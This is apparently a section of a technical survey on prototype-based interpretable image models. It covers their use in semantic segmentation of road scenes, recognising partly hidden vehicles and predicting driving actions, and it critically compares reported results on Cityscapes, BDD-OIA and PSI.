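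A user can reject a prototype and see the result within moments, without help from a machine-learning specialist. Donnelly and colleagues used the method to remove an artificial bias from a bird classifier and to debug a skin cancer classifier. The training loss stays within the chosen tolerance after every edit, as far as the ellipsoid is accurate. This doesn't guarantee accuracy on new images, so the edited model still needs to be retested.

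This kind of editing would work poorly for the tern. Water identifies nearly all the terns in the training photographs, and the wing prototype contributes little, so removing the water prototype would probably exceed the tolerance. Even if it didn't, the backbone would be unchanged, and the vector for the wing might still carry information about the water around it. Editing the last layer suits duplicates and minor background prototypes, but a class that depends mainly on its background needs retraining, and probably photographs with other backgrounds too.

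### Checking what a named concept looks like

In all these methods, a person has to work out what a prototype means from its picture. A concept bottleneck model avoids this by predicting named concepts, such as "red bill", and computing the class from those alone. But the names come from the training labels, and the model doesn't show whether its "red bill" prediction depends on the bill or on something that often appears with it.

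*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A separate network first cuts the image into parts and masks everything else. The model compares each part with its prototypes and turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. It stores each prototype's picture and list of concepts side by side in a table that a person can read. If only two prototypes in the table have the concept "red", "red" means that some part of the image looks like one of their two pictures.

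The design also ensures that each picture shows everything in its prototype's vector, because the model computes the vector from the picture. Halfway through training, the program projects the prototypes onto real image parts and keeps those pictures from then on.

A person can correct a concept by changing an entry in the table. Suppose the model is given a handwritten 3 and assigns it with a probability of 0.9 to a prototype that clearly shows a 3, but whose probability for the concept "digit 3" is only 0.1. The remaining 0.1 goes to a prototype with a probability of 0.95 for that concept. The prediction is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.185, so the model predicts that the digit is not a 3. If a person changes the first prototype's probability for the concept from 0.1 to 1, the prediction rises to 0.995 without retraining.

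Colamonaco and colleagues tested this on coloured digits after relabelling 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s in the training data. Removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%. Correcting their labels instead raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. The table for these digits has only 30 rows, and anyone can spot a mislabelled 3. They used 120 prototypes for photographs of faces, where concepts such as "pointy nose" leave more room for disagreement. They didn't test whether people find the wrong rows.

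Masking would remove the water around the tern before the comparison, although the network that cuts out the parts still processes the entire photograph. The bird experiment didn't test masking, because it treated each photograph as a single part. The model's species accuracy was 63.4%, about the same as the 63.6% of an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The model's main additional requirements are concept labels for the training images and a reliable way to cut out the parts.

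## Recognising road scenes and vehicles by prototypes and parts

Most of the bird and car photographs in the experiments so far show one object near the centre of the frame, and many are cropped to it. A camera on a vehicle records a whole street, where a van may fill a third of the frame while a distant cyclist, half hidden by a parked car, covers a few hundred pixels. After dark, both lose most of their colour and contrast. The vehicle's planning software also needs labels showing which pixels are road and which are people, so a single label for the whole image is of little use.

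Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, which requires a separate decision at each position. ProtoPNet doesn't suit this task because it keeps only each prototype's highest similarity score, discarding the number and location of the matches.

### One decision per position

*ProtoSeg* (Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2023) adapts ProtoPNet to segmentation by dropping the step that keeps only the highest score. Its backbone, the standard segmentation network DeepLabv2, produces a vector $\mathbf{z}$ of 64 numbers at each position of the feature map. The prototype layer scores the classes at each position with ProtoPNet's similarity formula and weighted sum. The network then enlarges the grid of class scores to the size of the photograph by interpolation. To explain a region, the program colours each pixel by the prototype with the highest score there and shows the training patches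 those prototypes came from. For pedestrians, some prototypes covered the legs, some the torso, and others the boundary between the person and the background.

Training follows ProtoPNet's stages, with ten prototypes per class, but leaves out the clustering and separation losses, which Sacha and colleagues found redundant. These losses are probably redundant because every training pixel has a label, so the network can already learn where the object is from the classification error. Pixel labels should also make pure background prototypes rarer, since a car prototype that matches sky causes errors on all the pixels labelled as sky.

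### Spreading the prototypes over the object

Pixel labels don't stop several prototypes of one class from matching the same part. ProtoSeg's diversity loss therefore compares the places where they match. For one training image, take all the positions labelled as cars. For each car prototype $\mathbf{p}$, a softmax turns its squared distances to those positions into a distribution $v(\mathbf{p})$ that adds up to 1. Jeffrey's divergence measures how much two such distributions $U$ and $V$ differ:

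$$D_J(U,V)=\tfrac12\sum_i U_i\log\frac{U_i}{V_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i V_i\log\frac{V_i}{U_i}$$

The loss for a class with $k$ prototypes is the average of $e^{-D_J}$ over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_J=\frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\sum_{i<j} e^{-D_J(v(\mathbf{p}_i),\,v(\mathbf{p}_j))}$$

The distribution is highest at the patches farthest from the prototype, the reverse of an activation map. This reversal matters little here, because two prototypes that match the same places still get the same distribution.

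Suppose a car covers just two positions, a wheel and a window. One prototype is at squared distances of 0 and 2 from the wheel and the window, and another is at 2 and 0. Their distributions are (0.12, 0.88) and (0.88, 0.12), so the divergence is 1.52 and the loss is 0.22. If both prototypes matched the wheel equally well, the loss would be 1.

This loss acts directly on locations, whereas TesNet penalises angles. It suits classes such as cars, whose prototypes can each cover a different part, better than sky or road, which have no distinct parts. Prototypes for sky and road presumably divide the area by texture or by whatever lies next to it.

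### Results on Cityscapes

Cityscapes contains 2,975 street photographs for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, each 1,024 pixels high and 2,048 wide. Sacha and colleagues used 19 classes. The usual measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels in both the predicted and labelled regions is divided by the number in at least one of them, and the results are averaged over the classes.

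With the diversity loss, mIoU on the validation images rose from 61.6% to 67.2%. The overlap between the most active regions of two prototypes of the same class fell from 58% to 24%. Pruning then removed about a third of the prototypes, from 188 to 128, with almost no change in mIoU. The comparison with the same network without prototypes depends heavily on pretraining:

| Network | Pretrained on | Validation mIoU | Test mIoU |
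|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | COCO | 71.4% | 70.4% |
| ProtoSeg | COCO | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| ProtoSeg | ImageNet | 67.2% | 67.0% |

The best ProtoSeg scores 3.4 points below DeepLabv2 on the test images, but the two had different pretraining. With the same pretraining, the gap is 13.6 points. Sacha and colleagues suggest that features learned from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, concentrate on object borders and make poorer prototypes. They write in their introduction that performance does not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with either gap.

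An average over 19 classes also hides the errors that matter most on a road. A gap of 3.4 points could mean a small loss on every class or a loss of 64 points on one. Within a class, large objects dominate the score. If a nearby pedestrian covers 100,000 pixels and a distant one covers 1,000, a network that labels the first perfectly and misses the second still scores 99%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because DeepLabv2 dates from 2017 and Sacha and colleagues point to transformers as the newer state of the art.

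### Small groups of prototypes at several scales

A distant car and a near one may show the same parts at very different sizes. DeepLabv2 handles this by running four convolutions in parallel, each with its weights spread over a larger area than the last, and adding the results. *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation* (Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues, 2024) keeps the four results separate and learns three prototypes per class at each scale, which makes 12 per class, or 228 for Cityscapes. A reader can then see whether a match came from fine detail or from a larger region.

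More prototypes would normally mean longer explanations. Their model, ScaleProtoSeg, therefore has a second training stage that combines the prototypes of each class into three groups. The activation of a group is a weighted geometric mean of its members' similarity scores:

$$g(\mathbf{z})=\prod_m s_m(\mathbf{z})^{w_m},\qquad w_m\ge 0,\quad \sum_m w_m=1$$

If a group has two equally weighted members with scores of 4 and 1, its activation is 2. If the second score falls to 0.01, the activation falls to 0.2, although an ordinary average would still be about 2. A group is therefore strongly active only if all its important members are. A further loss penalises the entropy of the weights, which is high when the weight is spread over many prototypes. Finally, the program sets weights below 0.05 to zero.

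On Cityscapes, this left an average of 3.4 prototypes per group and 111 in the whole model. In the best run, grouping reduced validation mIoU from 70.0% to 69.2%. Test mIoU was 68.5%, 1.5 points above ProtoSeg and 1.9 below DeepLabv2. For cars, the three groups corresponded to the lower part, the upper part and the main body. The upper-part group relied mostly on a fine-scale prototype and seemed to respond more to distant cars.

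ScaleProtoSeg's clearest gain over ProtoSeg is in the last layer. Porta and colleagues counted how many prototypes had a noticeable weight for a class, and found 134 in ProtoSeg and 13 in ScaleProtoSeg, their own model. The average size of a weight after training was 0.523 in ProtoSeg and 0.071 in ScaleProtoSeg. With 19 classes, ProtoPNet's starting weights have an average size of 0.526, so the stage meant to remove reasoning by elimination had hardly changed anything in ProtoSeg. A trained ProtoSeg may therefore label a pixel "road" largely because it doesn't resemble a bus, a tree or a person.

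Other measures are less favourable. Porta and colleagues adapted the consistency and stability scores of Huang and colleagues to the five Cityscapes classes with labelled parts. Stability rose from 27.0% to 32.5%, but consistency fell from 34.5% to 31.1%. In both models, only about a third of the prototypes consistently match the same part of the object. Pruning can also remove too many prototypes. In one example from Porta and colleagues, ProtoSeg had a single prototype left for the class "rider", so it would explain every cyclist or motorcyclist by comparison with one exemplar.

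### Estimating the cost of the prototype layer

A vehicle has to process many frames a second, so a builder should check what the prototypes add to the computation. The squared distance between a patch and a prototype expands to

$$\lVert\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2+\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2-2\,\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{p}$$

The last term takes nearly all the work, because it needs one multiplication per channel for every pair of patch and prototype. The cost is therefore approximately

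$$\text{multiplications}\approx\text{prototypes}\times\text{positions}\times\text{channels}$$

ProtoSeg has 64 channels and 190 prototypes, of which 128 remain after pruning. If the backbone reduces the height and width of a Cityscapes photograph by a factor of 8, the resulting grid is 128 by 256, or 32,768 positions. The prototype layer then needs 190 × 32,768 × 64, or about 0.40 billion, multiplications per frame before pruning and 0.27 billion after. A reduction factor of 16 would quarter the number of positions and therefore the number of multiplications.

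By comparison, a bird ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes, 49 positions and 128 channels takes about 0.013 billion multiplications. The street scene takes about thirty times as many, despite having a tenth of the prototypes, because it has far more positions. The prototype layer still takes much less computation than the backbone. A single 3 by 3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels, on the same grid as the street scene, takes 9 × 256 × 256 × 32,768, or 19 billion multiplications, and a deep backbone has many layers of roughly this size.

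The estimate helps rule out a bad design, but it doesn't predict speed. By the same formula, ScaleProtoSeg's 111 remaining prototypes need less computation than ProtoSeg's 128. Yet Porta and colleagues measured 5.1 iterations per second on Cityscapes for ScaleProtoSeg and 52.5 for ProtoSeg. They attribute the slowdown to the grouping step, which their code probably doesn't run in parallel. If one iteration is one frame, a car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 metres between frames with ScaleProtoSeg and 0.26 metres with ProtoSeg. A builder should therefore time the complete model on the vehicle's own hardware.

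### Recognising a vehicle that is partly hidden

ProtoSeg labels whatever is visible, but it cannot represent that something is in front of a car. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020) added this ability to a part-based classifier. Its CompositionalNets replace the last layers of an ordinary network with a model of where each part should be and what may be covering it.

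The model starts with a dictionary of vectors that represent recurring patterns, such as the side of a school bus or the top of a bicycle wheel. Like prototypes, the vectors are compared with patches, in this case by angle. The model has no projection step, however, so no exemplar matches a vector exactly.

The model stores templates of the patterns to expect at each position in the image, such as tyres low in the frame and windows above them. Since a car looks different from the front and from the side, each class has four templates, which come to represent different viewpoints. Kortylewski and colleagues describe the result as a simple And-Or graph with two layers. Unlike ProtoPNet, the model lowers the score when a part is in the wrong place.

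A plain template would also lower the score for every part that is out of sight. The model therefore has five occluder models, learned from photographs without any of the target objects, which describe what patches generally look like. At each position $i$, let $E_i$ be the logarithm of how probable the patch is under the template and $O_i$ the same for the best occluder model. The score of the template is

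$$s=\sum_i \max(E_i,\,O_i)$$

The positions where $O_i$ is larger form a map of what is in the way. Here is an invented example, in which a pedestrian stands in front of a car's rear wheel and the occluder value is −4 everywhere:

| Position | Car template | Bus template | Car with occluder | Bus with occluder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Door | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
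| Side window | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Rear wheel (hidden) | −10 | −5 | −4 | −4 |
| Total | −13 | −12 | −7 | −11 |

Without the occluder model, the bus scores one point higher than the car because the pedestrian's clothes, though a poor match for either, look slightly more like the side of a bus than a wheel. With the occluder model, the hidden position lowers both scores equally, and the car scores higher because it matches the visible parts better. The explanation would show which parts matched, the viewpoint, and an outline of the pedestrian as the obstruction.

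Kortylewski and colleagues tested the model on COCO vehicles that were partly hidden in the original photographs. They used ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, as the backbone and compared the model with ResNeXt's usual classifier. They trained one version of each on only fully visible COCO vehicles, and another version also on copies with artificial obstructions pasted over them, which made the training set five times as large.

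| Share of the vehicle hidden | Test images | ResNeXt | CompositionalNet | ResNeXt, pasted obstructions | CompositionalNet, pasted obstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,036 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 20–40% | 768 | 92.9% | 94.8% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| 40–60% | 306 | 87.6% | 93.5% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| 60–80% | 73 | 73.9% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 91.8% |

Without pasted obstructions in the training images, the CompositionalNet gets 13 more of the 73 images of badly hidden vehicles right than an ordinary network does. With them, its lead shrinks to two images, too few to mean much. The part model copes better with obstructions that were not in its training images, which matters because no training set can include everything that might stand in front of a car. But extra training on pasted obstructions gives an ordinary network most of the same benefit, though not the map of the obstruction.

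This robustness also depends on two extra losses that keep the dictionary and the templates close to the features of real images. Without them, average accuracy on artificially hidden vehicles fell from 94.1% to 84.4%, about the same as an ordinary ResNeXt. The method does much worse with more varied objects. On 100 ImageNet classes with 60–80% of the object hidden, the better of two CompositionalNets reached 16.0% and a ResNeXt trained with blanked-out patches reached 10.5%. On fully visible objects, the CompositionalNet was about three points behind the ResNeXt.

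All these tests used images cropped around one object. To find vehicles in a whole scene, Kortylewski and colleagues slide the templates over the feature map and locate the corners of the bounding box using votes from the visible parts. They also model the surroundings separately from the object. To find badly hidden objects, a detector has to accept weaker evidence, and then a patch of blue sky may be enough to produce a false detection of an aeroplane. Giving the surroundings less weight limits these false detections and controls the influence of the background more directly than any of the bird models does.

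The 2020 comparison included no vision transformers, so the CompositionalNet's lead over ResNeXt is not evidence that it outperforms newer backbones. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) later tested a CompositionalNet alongside three vision transformers. The CompositionalNet was chosen because it had outperformed other models designed for hidden objects.

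### Weather, pedestrians and traffic signs

BDD100K is a larger and more varied collection of driving images than Cityscapes, which shows streets in daylight and mostly fair weather. In *A comparative study of interpretable image classification models*, Bajcsi, Bajcsi and colleagues (2023) used BDD100K to compare three models: the whole-image prototype network of Li and colleagues, ProtoPNet, and BagNet, which has no prototypes. The team, two of whom worked at the vehicle supplier Bosch, hoped that such models would speed up the search for the causes of failures and help driver-assistance systems meet regulatory requirements.

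The paper's driving example labels the weather as clear or foggy and shows a BagNet heat map. Fog affects the whole scene, so a network could do well on this task without recognising any road users. In the journal version, Bajcsi and colleagues (2023) also propose judging interpretability automatically by testing whether a linear classifier can separate the prototypes of different classes. On handwritten digits, ProtoPNet's prototypes were 97.9% separable with the separation loss and 84.8% without it, although the network without it also trained for four times as long. Separable prototypes help the classifier, but people may still not recognise what they show. The study is therefore better evidence of industrial interest in these methods than of their success on the road.

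Lieb and Kaszta (2025), in *Explainable image segmentation with wavelet-network*, tried to make the features themselves transparent. They replaced ProtoSeg's backbone with wavelets, fixed filters that split an image into a coarse average and layers of detail. In the best version, each decision depends on a region of just 16 by 16 pixels, so distant parts of the image can't affect it. The model was much less accurate than ProtoSeg, reaching 39.2% mIoU on Cityscapes images reduced to 128 by 256 pixels, compared with ProtoSeg's 67.0% on full-size images. Some of the gap is due to resolution. The model did better on buildings, sky and vegetation than on people and traffic lights, which it labelled inconsistently. Lieb and Kaszta suggest that some classes were too rare in the training data.

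There is little evidence on how well these networks recognise pedestrians and traffic signs. The Cityscapes studies include both among 19 classes, but their main averages don't show how many the networks missed. Signs look like a promising use for prototypes because each type has a fixed design that a person can quickly compare with an example. Pedestrians are harder because their clothing and posture vary, and missing one matters far more than misreading a building. A convincing test would count missed pedestrians and signs by distance and by how much of each was hidden, both by day and at night. PIP-Net relied on colour in the bird experiments, so it may do worse in the dark.

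### Why naming a car model is a different task

Stanford Cars does not fill this gap, even though prototype networks exceed 90% accuracy on it. Every photograph contains a car, usually large and in plain view, and the network only has to decide which of 196 models it is. It never has to decide whether there is a vehicle, how many there are or where they end. The test counts confusing two model years of the same saloon as an error, although this makes no difference to a driver. It does not cover errors such as mistaking a trailer for open road, which could be fatal.

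The training also favours the wrong features for driving. With ProtoPNet's separation loss, a network trained to name car models learns what distinguishes one grille from another. A driving system needs the features that all vehicles share, including vehicles that aren't in the dataset. A 92% result on Stanford Cars therefore shows that prototypes can separate similar objects in good photographs, as they do with similar species of sparrow, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the same network would detect a van partly hidden by a hedge.

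## Predicting the driving action from prototypes in the camera image

A driving system has to turn what it recognises into an action, and the right action can depend on where an object is. For example, a car has to stop for a red light above its own lane, but may not have to stop for one that controls the turning lane beside it. *InAction* (Jing, Xia and colleagues, 2022) uses a prototype network to predict the action directly from the camera image. The network resembles ProtoPNet, but its classes are driving actions instead of bird species, and it keeps the position of every match.

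### Two collections of driving decisions

The larger dataset used to test InAction is BDD-OIA, which Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) presented in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. It consists of 22,924 five-second clips from BDD100K, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Mechanical Turk workers marked which of four actions were possible: moving forward, stopping or slowing down, going left, and going right. Going left or right includes changing lanes as well as turning. The workers also chose from 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green" and "obstacles on the left lane".

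Several actions can be correct for the same image, but a recording of the car's motion shows only the one the driver chose. When Xu and colleagues took their labels from motion sensors instead, only 205 of 11,236 training images showed the car going left or right, so a model trained on those labels would almost never predict a turn.

The other collection, *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021), contains 15-second recordings of encounters between a car and a pedestrian who might collide. Annotators decided frame by frame what the driver should do and explained why in their own words. The current version has 196 encounters and 74 annotators. In more than 30% of the encounters, there was a moment when fewer than half the annotators agreed on any one answer about whether the pedestrian intended to cross. The driving decisions are probably also debatable at times.

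InAction used an earlier version of PSI with 110 videos and three actions: maintain speed, slow down and stop. A program split the written reasons into short segments and grouped them by meaning into 29 categories.

### Two branches and two predictions

The backbone comes from an object detector trained on BDD100K and produces a 7 by 7 grid of patches for each frame. In the prototype branch, each action has six prototypes, or 24 in total on BDD-OIA and 18 on PSI. The network uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula to compare each prototype with every patch, and ProtoPNet's clustering and separation losses to associate each prototype with its action. Jing and colleagues report that the number of prototypes hardly affected the results once each action had more than three.

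The branch for human-written reasons starts from the ten patches that best match any prototype. It joins each patch's vector to the average of the whole grid, which adds some information about the scene to a detail such as a brake light. One small network then uses these vectors to predict the reasons annotators would give, and another, with three layers, uses them to predict the action.

A single linear layer combines the prototype branch's activation maps with the predicted reasons to make its own prediction of the action. A person can read this layer because it only multiplies and adds. However, the model's final answer is the sum of this prediction and the one from the three-layer network, whose calculation is opaque. For example, if the linear layer gives "forward" a probability of 0.4 and the three-layer network gives it 0.9, a model that accepts any action with an average above 0.5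 will choose "forward", even though the linear layer alone would have rejected it.

For video, the model predicts an action from each frame and then computes a weighted average,

$$\hat{y}=\sum_{i=1}^{15}\delta_i\,\hat{y}_i$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction from frame $i$ and the weights $\delta_i$ are positive and add up to 1. A separate layer learns to give more weight to informative frames. With three frames, predictions of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for "slow down" and weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would give 0.74, compared with 0.57 for a plain average. The weights show a reader which moment mattered. But the model judges each frame separately before averaging, so it has no direct measure of how fast a pedestrian is approaching. The 15 frames also cover only half a second. InAction uses this weighting only on PSI, because on BDD-OIA it follows Xu and colleagues in using just the last frame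 of each clip.

### Why the position of a red light matters

InAction's linear layer receives all 49 similarity scores of each prototype, not just the highest as in ProtoPNet. The score of action $k$ on BDD-OIA is

$$\text{score}_k=\sum_{j=1}^{24}\sum_{i=1}^{49}w_{kji}\,s_{ji}+\sum_{e=1}^{21}v_{ke}\,r_e$$

where $s_{ji}$ is the similarity of prototype $j$ to the patch at position $i$, $r_e$ is the predicted probability of reason $e$, and $w_{kji}$ and $v_{ke}$ are learned weights. The same match can therefore count differently in different places. If a red-light prototype scores 4 at the top of the view, where its weight for "forward" is −0.5, it removes 2 points. If it scores 4 on a brake light near the bottom, where its weight is −0.05, it removes only 0.2.

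Jing and colleagues give the example of a test photograph in which annotators allowed both moving forward and turning left. The model gave these actions scores of 3.750 and 1.351, or probabilities of 0.977 and 0.794. One of the "stop or slow down" prototypes best matches training patches that show red traffic lights. Its weights for "forward" are negative across the upper part of the view, so a red light there lowers the score for moving forward. Its weights for "turn left" are clearly negative in the top-left corner and nearly neutral elsewhere. The layer apparently learned this pattern because a light on the left is more likely to govern a left turn.

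This flexibility makes the explanation very long. Each action has 1,197 inputs, made up of 1,176 similarity scores (24 prototypes at 49 positions) and the 21 reasons. Keeping only the highest score of each prototype would have left 45 inputs. A finer grid would locate a light better, but at 14 by 14 each action would have 4,725 inputs. The red-light example shows the maps of four prototypes, which cover 196 of the 1,197 inputs, so a reader can't reconstruct the score of 3.750 from them.

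A program could shorten the explanation without changing the model by adding up the 49 products for each prototype and showing 24 prototype totals and 21 reason totals. The full map would still be available for any prototype that looks important. Nobody has checked whether people would find this clear.

Location on a 7 by 7 grid is also coarse. BDD-OIA frames are 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, so each position covers an area about 183 by 103 pixels. Two distant traffic lights for neighbouring lanes could easily share one position. The layer also only adds up the contribution of each match, although Jing and colleagues describe it as using the relationships between objects. It can't represent a rule such as "the red light matters unless a police officer is waving traffic through" unless the backbone has already encoded that combination in a single patch.

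### Better at giving reasons than at choosing actions

The baseline is OIA, Xu and colleagues' own model. It detects objects, selects the ten most relevant to driving, and predicts actions and reasons from them and the whole scene. These are the overall results, with accuracy for PSI's single correct action and F1 for everything else:

| Model | PSI action | PSI reasons | BDD-OIA action | BDD-OIA reasons |
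|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIA, as first published | – | – | 0.734 | 0.422 |
| OIA, run by the InAction team | 0.643 | 0.189 | 0.705 | 0.501 |
| InAction, last frame | 0.719 | 0.277 | 0.714 | 0.565 |
| InAction, 15 frames | 0.734 | 0.285 | – | – |

InAction's lead on PSI is large, and the score for "stop", the rarest action, improved most, from 0.463 to 0.672. Most of the lead comes from single frames, since adding the other 14 frames contributes only 0.015. The test set is a fifth of the 110 videos, so it covers just 22 encounters, and the samples within each one overlap heavily. A few unusual encounters could change the result considerably.

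On BDD-OIA, InAction's score for predicting actions is 0.009 above the team's rerun of OIA but 0.020 below OIA's published result. The two OIA results differ by 0.029, about three times InAction's lead over the rerun, so there is no good evidence that its prototypes improve the choice of action. The gain in predicting reasons is more convincing, because InAction scores higher than both OIA results.

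Errors in the labels limit what these scores can show. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a BDD-OIA image labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible, so a model that correctly reported no green light would lose points.

### Later results on the same images

Hu and colleagues, including InAction's first author, dropped prototypes and reached an action F1 of 0.750 with the last frame and 0.762 with 15 frames. The vision-language model GPT-4V writes short descriptions of the objects that matter for driving, and a detector locates the kinds of objects mentioned most often. The network scores each object and each description for every action, then combines the average of the 16 highest object scores with the highest description score. A reader therefore has 17 items to examine instead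 of 1,197 inputs, although each item's score also depends on features of the whole scene.

The same study tested five vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, without training them on BDD-OIA. Their action F1 was between 0.447 and 0.563, below the 0.601 of an ordinary ResNet trained on the task. The models had 7 to 40 billion parameters, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

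InAction is still competitive at predicting reasons. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best reason scores in its comparison, with an overall F1 of 0.551 and an average of 0.384 across the 21 reasons. The comparison leaves out InAction, which had a higher overall score (0.565) and a lower average (0.347). The new model's action F1 was 0.710, about the same as InAction's.

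The new model's scores vary widely between individual reasons, which these averages don't show. It reached 0.795 for a traffic light as the reason to stop, but only 0.114 for a rider in the way, the result an engineer would most want to know about. It scored zero on three rare reasons.

Not all results on BDD-OIA use the same images. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing labels, leaving 2,236 of the original 4,572 test images. For PSI, Hu and colleagues used a newer version whose three actions are to increase, decrease or maintain speed. Their overall F1 of 0.571 can't be compared with InAction's accuracy of 0.734.

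### Whether the stated reason controls the action

Jing and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with selected pictures, which show three of the 24 prototypes, the red-light example and a few cases where InAction did better than OIA. They ran no user study, so it is unknown whether people could use the explanations to spot a wrong decision, a task at which HIVE's participants did badly. They also did not test faithfulness, for example by erasing the red light from the photograph or moving it to another corner and checking whether the action changed. Such a test is especially important because the three-layer network might keep the action the same even when the readable evidence changes.

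A high reason score can't replace this test, because it measures agreement with annotators, and a model can predict the reasons people would give while choosing the action on other grounds. Hosseini Azad and colleagues propose a joint F1, which gives credit only when both the action and the reason are right, and their model scored 0.487. The joint F1 is stricter, but it still compares labels. Their model also uses the action as an input when predicting the reasons, so the reason is partly inferred from a decision already made.

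The opposite design uses fixed rules to derive the action from the reasons. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) lists such rules for BDD-OIA. For example, the car may turn left if it is in the left-turn lane, has a green light for the turn or is following a turning car, provided that no obstacle, solid line or missing lane prevents it. A person can check these six conditions quickly, but the network still has to recognise them, and it can get the action right without doing so. If a red light and a pedestrian are both reasons to stop under the rules, a network trained only on actions could confuse the two and still stop at the right moments.

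Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used prototypes to make this confusion less likely. Each prototype is the average feature vector of a few labelled frames for one reason, and the network recognises a reason by the distance between a frame's features and the prototypes. With 126 labelled images, a measure of how much the network merges different reasons fell from 0.82 to 0.35. The F1 for reasons rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but this gain is uncertain because results varied so much between runs. InAction's reason scores were much higher because it was trained with reason labels on all 16,082 training images.

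Tests of the kind that InAction lacks have produced worrying results for another model. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines a model that writes out its reasoning and plans a path. In a simulator, the researchers placed a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned path's length changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so the researchers treat this result only as supporting evidence. In a separate test on 120 recorded clips, swapping only the reasoning text altered the planned forward motion less than changing any other input they tested.

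A good score doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the camera. *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark built from 2,610 driving scenarios, found that the accuracy of vision-language models fell by only 3.3% on average without the images.

InAction also labelled only recorded frames and never controlled a car, even in a simulator, so a wrong action had no effect on the next frame. On a real road, a policy that brakes slightly too late soon faces a situation that a careful driver's recordings may not contain, and neither BDD-OIA nor PSI can show how InAction would respond to it.

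## Attaching examples and concepts to a trained driving policy

A team whose policy already drives well may not want to train a replacement such as InAction just to get explanations. A prototype wrapper keeps the trained policy and replaces only its last layer. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) presented this design as PW-Net in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. They applied it to policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives.

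### Steering by similarity to chosen situations

PW-Net applies to a trained policy whose last layer is linear. An encoder turns the current situation $s$ into a vector $z$, and the last layer multiplies $z$ by a weight matrix to get the actions. PW-Net freezes the encoder and discards the last layer. The designer picks one or more exemplar situations for each action, such as a sharp left bend for steering left, and manually sets the weight $W'_{ij}$ that links exemplar $j$ to action $i$.

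Only the small linear layers in between are trained. For each exemplar, a layer $h_{ij}$ converts $z$ into a new vector, which PW-Net compares with the exemplar's vector $p_{ij}$ using ProtoPNet's similarity formula:

$$a'_i=\sum_j W'_{ij}\,\log\frac{d_{ij}^2+1}{d_{ij}^2+\varepsilon},\qquad d_{ij}=\lVert h_{ij}(z)-p_{ij}\rVert$$

Training adjusts these layers until the actions $a'_i$ match those of the original policy.

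Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), and a sharp left bend has a weight of −1 and a sharp right bend +1. A tanh function keeps the result within this range.

| Situation | Squared distance to left bend | Squared distance to right bend | Weighted sum | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle right bend | 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 + 1.10 = 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Sharp right bend | 3 | 0.1 | −0.29 + 2.40 = 2.11 | 0.97 |
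| Straight road | 2 | 2 | −0.41 + 0.41 = 0 | 0 |

The car goes straight when the two similarity scores cancel out. It would also go straight on a snow-covered track that resembled neither exemplar, because both scores would be close to zero. The action alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a display should include the scores.

The exemplar is a whole situation, so it doesn't show whether the match depended on the bend, the kerb or something else in view. The layers learn only to reproduce actions, so two situations can also be close simply because they call for the same action. *ProtoX* (2022), which also explains policies by prototypical situations, separates visual similarity from scenario similarity. It learns the first from the images and uses the second to explain why a policy takes the same action in situations that look different.

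PW-Net's explanations are built into the driving decisions only if the wrapped policy does the driving. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, found that PW-Net collected almost the same reward as the original policy in Car Racing, a simulator that rewards fast driving around a track (218.57 against 218.41). But in the video game Pong, it matched the original policy's action only 88.9% of the time. If the original policy kept control in Pong and the wrapper only supplied explanations, about one explanation in nine would be for an action the policy hadn't taken.

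### Letting a program choose the exemplars

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice of exemplars. A person can easily pick out a picture of a left bend, but choosing exemplars by hand is much harder for a simulated humanoid with 17 continuous controls, whose state is a long list of numbers.

Their program runs the trained policy and records each encoded situation with the action taken. It then sorts the situations by action. Car Racing's controls are continuous, so the program assigns each situation to one of four classes (accelerate, brake, left or right) based on its strongest control.

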